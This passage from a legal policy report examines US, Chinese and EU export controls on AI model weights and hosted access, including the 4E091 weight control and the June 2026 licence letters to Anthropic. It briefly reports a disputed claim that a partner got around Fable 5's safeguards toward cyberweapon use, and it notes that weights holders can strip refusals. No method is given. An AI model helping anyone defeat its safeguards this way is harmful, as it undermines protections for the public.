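NIH's approach is easier to apply, and new attacks cannot undermine it. But it also stops researchers from sharing models that would not expose anyone, and it makes published results harder to check because other scientists cannot run the model without approval. The notice covers only generative models, so it does not clearly apply to a program that sorts patients into risk groups, even though some such programs store training records in the model file.

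NIH calls the ban a temporary pause and acknowledges that researchers have developed techniques to reduce the risk. Its consultation on those techniques closed on 16 July 2025. In December 2025 NIH proposed a broader policy on which data needs controlled access, along with changes to its genomic data policy. AMIA (2026), a health informatics association, responded in March by urging NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. NIH does not appear to have issued the guidance it promised on sharing models, so when a project ends, researchers must still renew it or give up the models.

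## Model weights as a controlled item under export law

From January 2025 to November 2026, the US list of controlled exports included the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models. During that time, the Ohio hospital group could have emailed its patient letters to France without breaking export law (health privacy law is a separate matter), because a letter about a patient doesn't explain how to make or use anything. But a developer that had trained a large enough model only on public web pages needed a licence, or an exception, to send the weights abroad.

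### Commodities, software and technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main US export controls, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover three kinds of item. A commodity is a physical article or material. Software is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, such as a blueprint or a formula. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations do not cover information outside that definition, which is why the patient letters could be sent abroad.

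The department gives each item on its control list a code. The first digit stands for the field (4 is computers) and the letter for the kind of item (A is equipment, D is software and E is technology). Items that the regulations cover but the list does not name are called EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence.

Model weights do not fit well under any of the letters.

| Kind of item | Why weights might belong | Why they might not |
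|---|---|---|
| Commodity | They can travel on a physical drive | The file itself is not a physical article |
| Software | A model cannot run usefully without them | They are numbers, and the instructions are in separate code |
| Technology | They are information, obtained at great expense | Nobody reads them to learn how to make something |

The bureau was inconsistent about whether to classify AI as software or technology. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes AI models as software programs but lists their weights as technology, under the code 4E091. In January 2020, according to *Everything Is Not Terminator Exporting Our AI Biggering Our Values*, the bureau had listed a related product, AI programs that analyse satellite and aerial images, as software.

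In US law, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a deemed export), but releasing a compiled program generally does not. Once weights were classified as technology, an American laboratory could have been exporting them by giving a copy to a foreign engineer in its own building. The bureau avoided most of this problem by exempting people employed by companies from the United States and 18 partner countries.

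### The exclusion for published information

After a developer publishes its model's weights, it no longer matters whether they are classified as information or software, because the regulations exclude both when published. Material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on distributing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough.

Without this exclusion, putting weights online would be an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau has long treated making software available for download outside the United States this way. The exclusion prevents that result in case D, where a developer puts its weights online for anyone. If the Ohio group sent the same file privately to Shanghai, the regulations would apply, but the group would need a licence only if the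 file were on the list, or if the recipient or its purpose were restricted.

Publishing a file to everyone needs less permission than giving it to one hospital, for two reasons. A licence for one recipient achieves nothing when others can download the file. Requiring a licence to publish also raises free-speech problems that requiring a licence to sell does not.

The exclusion for published material does not cover weights if the developer lets only approved applicants download them and forbids those applicants to share them. The government can also make exceptions to the exclusion. Commerce has kept some encryption code under control even when the code is public, and since 2020 it has done the same for files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. It could write a similar exception for weights, but the AI Diffusion Rule did not include one.

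### The control on the largest models

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, though exporters had until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but one entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication).

The Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to count them. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. A model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, therefore takes about

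6 × *N* × *D* operations

A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The hospital models in the earlier examples are far below it. Labrak and colleagues trained their Nantes models on 168 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. A hospital could have sent such a model to any country without 4E091 applying, even if the model reproduced every letter in its training data.

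For models above the threshold, the rule required a licence for every destination. The bureau exempted companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries, provided they met security conditions and did not keep the weights in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Only ten EU members, including France but not Poland, were partners. The bureau would normally refuse applications to send weights to non-partner countries.

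The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer in Paris trained a model of this size on advanced chips covered by American controls, the weights were subject to American law, and sending them to Warsaw could require the American government's permission.

It even applied to a version of case A, in which a foreign company sends its data to an American data centre that trains a very large model and returns the weights. The weights counted as an American export, although the data had belonged to the customer from the start. The bureau warned cloud companies to be suspicious when the American subsidiary of a company from outside the partner countries ordered such a training run, because the weights would probably go to the parent.

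Three exclusions narrowed the control:

- It did not cover published weights.
- It did not cover weights that someone had made by training a published model further, unless the extra training was very large (more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and possibly more as published models improved).
- It did not cover models that had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model.

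Under the third exclusion, the threshold rose whenever anyone published a more capable model, and unpublished models up to roughly that level were no longer controlled. The publisher did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have loosened the US restrictions by releasing a better model. The bureau accepted this, reasoning that nobody has a motive to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free.

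### Why memorization made no difference

The bureau wanted to keep other countries from obtaining the models' capabilities. It feared the models would help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. It used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability, citing research that more computing generally produces a better model. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

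Under this reasoning, training data matters only because it gives the model abilities. The bureau gave the example that a model trained on data about chemical compounds might guide an amateur through making a weapon. Such a model would be dangerous even if it had retained no sentence of its training text and all of that text came from public textbooks. A regulator applying 4E091 therefore had no reason to run an extraction test, and a developer could not avoid the control by passing one.

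One technical note mentioned training data, but only to count the computing used to produce it. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model.

Perversely, this could have required a hospital to get a licence for a model trained on invented letters but not for one of the same size trained on real patients' letters. To protect patients, the Ohio group might train its small model on letters invented by a leading commercial model. A strict count would add the commercial model's 10^26 operations to the small model's own, so the small model could need a licence unless the exclusion for less capable models applied.

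### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the announcement did not legally repeal the rule, so 4E091 stayed on the list.

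Removing it from the control list took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The bureau had described the rule as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned whether the department could drop the rule by press release. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, addresses only that procedural question, not whether weights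 should be controlled, and GAO cannot repeal a regulation. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Throughout this period, a developer that sent covered weights abroad without a licence was breaking a written regulation and relying on the government's word that it would not act. Pillsbury describes companies as having to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

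The export control on model weights, 4E091, formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau says it never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed 4E091. The law firm lists two main provisions that remain, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips, and neither controls weights. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

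### Controls that still apply to weights

No entry on the list now names model weights, but an unpublished model can still need a licence because of its recipient or intended use. The regulations restrict exports to embargoed countries and to companies on a government blacklist. They also restrict exports that the sender knows are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles, or for certain military users. These restrictions apply to unpublished models of any size.

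The department can also tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get one before exporting two of its models to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Removing 4E091 therefore ended a general rule with a published threshold but left the government able to act case by case, which is harder for developers to plan for.

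None of these controls depends on what a model has memorized, unlike the Justice Department's rule on sensitive data.

### Models trained on weapons designs

Training data matters when the data is itself controlled. Suppose an American defence contractor trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 confidential specifications for a missile's fuel valve, so that its engineers can ask the model questions. The contractor would need a licence to send the specifications to a supplier in Lyon, but it is unclear whether it would need one to send the weights.

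Two U.S. departments might control the export of model weights. The State Department controls "technical data", meaning information required to design, make, operate or repair weapons. The Commerce Department controls technology for listed civilian and dual-use items, and for some less sensitive military ones. Classified designs are also subject to secrecy law. Neither department appears to have published guidance on whether weights trained on controlled documents are controlled.

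The case for treating model weights as controlled begins with the legal definitions, which cover information in any form. The State Department's rules include physical models and mock-ups that reveal technical data. The drafters had physical objects in mind, but the principle carries over to weights, because an object counts as controlled when someone can learn technical data from it. If the contractor's model outputs the valve's tolerances when prompted, the tolerances must be in the weights, by the same reasoning that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied to novels. Any other reading would also make evasion easy. A contractor could train a model on the specifications until it reproduced them, export the file and claim to have exported no documents.

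On one reading, Commerce's rules on foreign products could cover a model's weights even if the model had memorized nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies its regulations to foreign technology that is "commingled with or drawn from" controlled American technology, once the American part exceeds 25 percent of the value for most destinations or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For some jet-engine technology there is no minimum, and merely consulting the American material abroad is enough. A German company that lawfully received American engine data and trained a model on it has certainly consulted the data.

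But those provisions apply only if model weights count as technology, which is the point in dispute. Also, nobody has explained how to calculate what share of a model's value comes from one set of drawings among trillions of tokens.

Opponents point out that the regulations limit most technology controls to what is "required", meaning the part peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance. An engineer can identify the page of a specification that meets this description, but not the relevant numbers among 8 billion weights. Courts have also read these controls narrowly. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) concerned an American company that had sent a French company know-how for making missile parts. A federal appeals court held that the law covered only technical data significantly and directly related to listed weapons.

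A comparison with people supports the same conclusion. An engineer with twenty years' experience of missile valves may fly to Lyon for a holiday, and she exports technical data only if she tells someone there what she knows. Opponents of weight controls would likewise regulate a model's answers rather than the movement of its weights. The weakness of the comparison is that the engineer can refuse to talk and cannot be copied, while anyone who receives the weights can question the model without limit and train away its refusals.

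Opponents can also argue that Commerce would hardly have needed to create 4E091 if existing entries already covered weights. The new entry shows that the department did not think *all* advanced weights were covered, but it is weak evidence about the contractor's model. 4E091 was for general-purpose models, most of which had not been trained on missile specifications.

Extraction tests would settle some cases.

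| What testers find | How strong the case for control is |
|---|---|
| The model recites passages from the specifications | Strong, because the file reveals controlled information |
| It gives the correct tolerances in new words | Just as strong, because the law controls the information, however it is worded |
| It reveals no existing design but can produce a new valve that works | Unsettled |
| It knows no more than a model trained on public text | Weak, unless "drawn from" applies regardless of content |

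Export law differs most from data protection law in the third row. If a hospital's model learns the general signs of an ectopic pregnancy but retains nothing about Mme Durand, her privacy is safe. The contractor's model may be more useful to a foreign army than the 2,000 originals were if it learns how to design missile valves, even if it retains none of the originals. Export law defines technology as information necessary to make something, and a general method can meet that definition as well as a particular drawing can. A low rate of memorization is therefore much less reassuring under export law.

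A weights file that anyone can run and query does not qualify for the export exemption for encrypted data, though a contractor might argue that the weights resemble an encrypted file with the prompt as the key. Both Commerce and State let companies send properly encrypted technical information abroad without treating it as an export, as long as nobody abroad receives the means to read it. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls those means "access information" and gives decryption keys and passwords as examples. The exemption also requires strong, recognised encryption from sender to recipient, which such a weights file lacks.

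The sensible reading is that weights are controlled when someone could realistically get controlled information out of them. The contractor can ask either department for a formal ruling on its own model instead of relying on that reading. Until it has a ruling, it would be wise to handle the weights like the specifications, because the government can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if it was an honest mistake.

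Publishing the weights would be a poor way to avoid export controls. In a 2015 proposal, the State Department took the position that people need its approval before they release technical data to the public, so the contractor would risk a violation that it could never undo.

### China's recommendation algorithms and the EU's list

China restricts the export of some algorithms according to what they are used for. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 they added technology for pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis, which describes the algorithm TikTok uses to choose the next video. The change was deliberately timed, as the US government was then pressing TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business. ByteDance said it would comply with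 the new restriction, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

The US government feared that data about American TikTok users would reach China, and that the Chinese government could influence what those users watched. The Chinese government wanted to stop TikTok's algorithm from going to the United States. In September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of TikTok's technology and the licensing of its intellectual property. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, a new American joint venture agreed to retrain the algorithm on US users' data and to keep the algorithm in the US cloud of Oracle, one of the investors.

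Retraining replaces the weights, so it can remove whatever an old model retained about its users, but it leaves the system's design and training methods in place. China's catalogue restricts that technology regardless of the data used to train the model. A company could therefore hold weights trained entirely in Texas on Texans' data and still need Chinese permission for the technology behind them.

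Unlike 4E091, the Chinese entry has no computing-power threshold. It therefore better suits systems whose value lies in their design, but it is also vaguer, because even an online shop that suggests shoes uses data analysis to personalise information. This breadth leaves much to officials' discretion.

The EU has no equivalent of either control. Its 2021 dual-use regulation has a common list of sensitive goods, software and technology, which had no entry for AI model weights as of its 2025 update. Much like American law, the regulation excludes technology in the public domain. It also lets national authorities require a licence for unlisted items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, for military use. A French hospital group that sends weights to Boston will therefore worry about the GDPR but hardly about export control. A French missile manufacturer would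 face the same unanswered question as the American contractor, because the EU list and national arms laws cover technology for weapons.

### Whether governments should control weights

The case for controlling model weights is that training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work, but copying its weights takes only ordinary computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might have the model's abilities permanently. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a hosted model refuse dangerous requests. Controls on chips do not solve this problem, since a country that cannot train such a model may still be able to run a stolen one.

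The bureau also argued that controlling weights would have few drawbacks, because foreigners could still use the models over a network, and the rule added no restrictions on that use. This was an advantage over banning the models, but it also limited what the control could achieve, since a hostile user who could get around a hosted model's safeguards did not need the weights.

The bureau observed that developers already guard their most advanced weights closely for commercial reasons. Critics can argue that a licence requirement adds little protection against theft, since thieves would ignore it. The requirement could restrain developers who would willingly sell the weights or store them in a poorly protected data centre abroad, but that is a narrower benefit than the bureau's warnings about terrorists suggested.

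Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A huge model built for conversation would have needed a licence, while a small one built for biology would not, even though it could be more dangerous.

Foreign competition is the most serious difficulty. A control on American weights works only while nobody abroad publishes a model that is as good, which is why the 2025 rule used a moving threshold. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. That rules out published weights as a chokepoint, but chips are a better one, and the bureau kept its chip controls when it dropped the control on weights in November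 2026.

A control is still defensible if it is limited to a few unpublished models well ahead of the published ones, because a buyer could not download those models.

### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. Programmers used this argument against export controls in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, holding that programmers express ideas through source code and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. In 2000 another appeals court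 also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights are harder to defend on this ground because the judges in both cases relied on the fact that programmers read source code and learn from it. Nobody wrote the 8 billion numbers in a model, and people can't read them for their ideas. Defenders of open-weight models reply that researchers do study weights, and that publishing them lets other scientists check and extend the work. That is true, but it is a better argument for protecting the act of publishing than for protecting the file itself.

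Even if weights are speech, they also perform functions, as software does. In 2001, in a case about software for copying DVDs, a federal appeals court applied a more lenient test to restrictions on what code does than to restrictions on ideas. The same test would probably apply to a rule aimed at what a model enables people to build, and national security is a weighty reason under that test.

The objection is therefore weak against a licence for selling unpublished weights to one foreign buyer, which is all that 4E091 required, but it would be much stronger against a licence for posting weights online. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, and the panel in Bernstein's case found that requiring prior permission without prompt access to a judge was unconstitutional. Courts would probably strike down a future rule on open-weight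 models unless it provided that access.

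## Whether access to a hosted model is an export

With hosted access, foreign users receive a model's answers but not its weights. From 2009 the US Commerce Department took the position that using hosted software was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use either of two Claude models. It withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

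### Export, release and deemed export

In the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports and deemed exports, and *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines releases.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner | The Ohio hospital group emails its model's weights to Lyon |
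| Release | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing | An Ohio engineer explains unpublished source code to a colleague in Lyon |
| Deemed export | Letting a foreign person who is in the United States have technology or source code, whether by a release or by another kind of transfer (object code does not count) | The group gives that source code to a French employee in Ohio |

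Object code is the compiled form of a program, which computers run and people can barely read. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers foreign companies. The law treats a deemed export as going to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

When a doctor in Lyon queries the Ohio group's model, her prompt and the model's answer cross the border, but the weights do not. The answer can still be an export. If the missile contractor's model gives an engineer in Lyon the fuel valve's tolerances, the contractor has released controlled technology in writing, just as if it had emailed the tolerances. A regulator can reach that conclusion without deciding what the weights contain.

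A release has to reveal something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive data is broader, because its definition of access includes the ability to obtain data.

Giving someone a password can also require a licence if using it releases controlled technology or software to them. A password that lets an engineer copy unpublished weights from the server therefore differs from an ordinary user's account.

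### Three opinions on cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that export rules did not apply to renting out computing power over the internet, because the provider was selling a service and was not sending the customer any commodity, software or technology. The bureau added that the provider would not normally be the exporter if the customer exported the results, and that it did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

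The bureau still counts it as an export if a provider sends controlled software or unpublished instructions for using the service. It also restricts some services themselves under a separate rule, § 744.6. Under that rule, Americans need a licence for work that they know will directly help someone make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if nothing leaves the United States.

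The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned the provider's own staff. The bureau reasoned that if a provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it makes no deemed export when one of its foreign administrators sees that data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) objected that the first two opinions covered few situations and left customers with the burden of compliance. Lawyers often cite the 2011 opinion in support of remote use, but it does not address users abroad.

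The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to addressing hosted models. It concerned an online shop whose customers ran programs on the shop's servers instead of downloading them. The bureau decided that the shop exported no software, because a foreign customer only sent in data and got processed data back. Foreign governments could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server without a licence, although some would have needed a licence to receive a copy. DeButts (2014) thought the opinion completed the guidance on how providers could serve foreign customers without triggering export rules.

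But the bureau added that "there may be export of technology in this context". That reservation matters more for a language model than for an encryption program, because a model can give users information they did not have, while an encryption program returns the customer's own data in scrambled form.

The bureau wrote the opinions in reply to particular companies, and it warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Companies have nevertheless built their businesses on them, and all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

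### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its newly released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

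Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department privately impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies, typically about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

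The two sides disagreed about what had prompted it, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Neither account concerned what the models had retained from their training data.

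On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5.

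The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned that day, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticises the government for settling the matter in private letters. Other developers still do not know what triggered the order or what Anthropic did to satisfy the government.

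### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on one provision of a statute and one of the export regulations.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides for controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It supports the form of Lutnick's order because it allows interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence. But it applies to technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. That process involves several departments and a public comment period. There is no public sign that the government put either Claude model through it.

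The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The item need not be on the control list, so the lack of an entry for hosted models does not rule out this ground. The department also had some factual basis for concern, since hacking tools are useful to spies.

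Lutnick's order was broader than the provision, which concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries. The order also covered a nurse in Toronto and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in California. The government could answer this objection by arguing that any foreign account might end up in the hands of Chinese intelligence, but so might an American's account, which the order didn't cover.

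Both provisions also require an export, a reexport (sending the item on from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country. Neither provision makes using a hosted model count as one of these. The order's validity therefore depends on whether a user's access fits the definitions.

The bureau might have done better to rely on § 744.6, the rule on services that it mentioned in 2009. In 2021 it extended that rule to cover support for foreign military intelligence. The bureau could have used the rule to stop Anthropic from serving particular users without calling their access an export, but could hardly have used it to justify a worldwide ban.

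### Whether a prompt releases a model

The Harvard Law Review argues that Anthropic releases nothing when it lets someone use Fable. The user receives only a reply and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but under a different statute.

The government could respond that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which is difficult but possible. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports, so access does not count as a release merely because someone could extract the underlying information with enough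 work.

The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but weaker for a laboratory that has collected millions of answers, because the laboratory then has much of what a control on the weights would have kept from it. That would justify action against the laboratory or a limit on the number of questions, but not a ban that applies before a user's first prompt.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exclusion for published software. This is a poor argument, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy, and sending users a model's replies does not publish its weights.

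The government's best argument is that the model's answers are themselves exports. Rozenshtein points out that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that controlled items include some hacking software. An answer that explains how to build such software might therefore be controlled technology, and the government would not have to show that the user received any part of the model. If Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, the department could defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution.

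This argument fits the 2014 opinion, which left open the possibility that a user receives technology, but it relies on facts that the two sides disputed. Lutnick did not clearly rely on it in the letter, because he restricted the models themselves and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with controlled items. A rule against particular kinds of answer would match the legal definition much better, although a developer with unreliable safeguards might still have to shut the model down to comply.

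The hospital group's French partner can use the Ohio model freely if only the model's answers can be exports, because a patient's diagnosis is not technology. If access itself is an export, Commerce could require a licence for the partner's first question, even if the model had memorized nothing. European regulators also treat remote access from abroad as a transfer, but only when it makes personal data available.

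### Kessler's defence

In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked the department on 18 June to confirm its legal authorities and say whether it had consulted other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July.

Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. He also said that is-informed letters do not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through.

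His answer on procedure may be right for section 744.22(b), but it does not address section 4817, which requires the departments to work together to identify a technology before Commerce controls it. In the testimony that S&P Global reported, he also did not explain why an answer on a foreign user's screen is an export.

Kessler was clearer about how the government might use the power again. In an executive order of 2 June, the president asked developers to voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

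### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering giving the bureau explicit power over remote access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the 2018 statute to let the government control foreigners' use of regulated items over a network, including the internet. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the month before.

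Critics of the June letter argue that Congress would not need this bill if the bureau already had the power. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, partly supports them because the sponsors say the existing statute does not explicitly address remote access. But legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to bills that have not become law. The bureau's opinions are better evidence against the letter because they show how it understood its powers for 17 years.

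The Senate's banking committee received the House bill on 13 January. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action as of June, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since. Even if the bill passes, the government will still have to show that a hosted model, or something in it, is an item the export regulations cover.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with some employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion says it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government exceeded its powers under the export statute.

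That is a sensible choice of argument, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. Legion has a better chance of showing that the department acted outside its powers than of showing that it misjudged the danger.

Legion also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that the president may not restrict under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This argument is harder to win because Lutnick relied on the 2018 export statute, so Legion would first have to show that a limit in the emergency powers law applies to his order.

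The court may never rule on any of this. The department withdrew the requirement a week after Legion filed, and courts usually dismiss a case when they have nothing left to cancel. Legion could reply that the government might issue the same order again, and Kessler's testimony would support that argument. As of early December 2026, no ruling or dismissal appears to be public.

### Renting chips abroad

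The bureau took a different approach to remote access with a new rule in November 2026. Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent computers containing them in other countries, such as Malaysia. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around the chip controls this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

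The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country. It applies when the sender knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence is for the chips, and the rule does not classify a Chinese company's use of them to train a model as an export or import.

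"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 of these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the rescinded control on weights. The new rule can therefore affect far smaller training runs. But its threshold is based on the computing power supplied, not the size of the model, so a company could stay below it by renting 700 chips for longer.

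If the Shanghai hospital rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model on its own patients' letters, a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send the chips there, even though the letters are Chinese and the finished model may have memorized none of them. Morrison Foerster explains that if the data centre already had the chips and took on the hospital later, this change of use can also require a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to get one. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, because it does not see the same security threat in them.

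*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing. A provider still exports nothing merely by supplying computing power, but the chips it uses to do so may need a licence. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were lawful.

The three approaches find the border crossing in different places.

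| Approach | What crosses the border | A doctor in Lyon queries a model in Ohio | The Shanghai hospital trains a model in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of 2009 to 2014 | Code or technology that the user receives | No export, unless the answer contains controlled technology | Renting out the computers is not an export |
| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Access to a named model | An export, if Commerce has named the model | Not covered |
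| Rule of November 2026 | The chips | Not covered | Supplying the chips needs a licence above the threshold |

The November rule's new licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and foreign transfers of chips, so it would not apply if the Shanghai hospital rented 1,000 chips that had never left a data centre in Texas. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as a restriction on overseas data centres. The same rule removed model weights from the control list, so the hospital could usually take its finished model home from Texas without a licence.

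## Courts on imported models and copies inside weights

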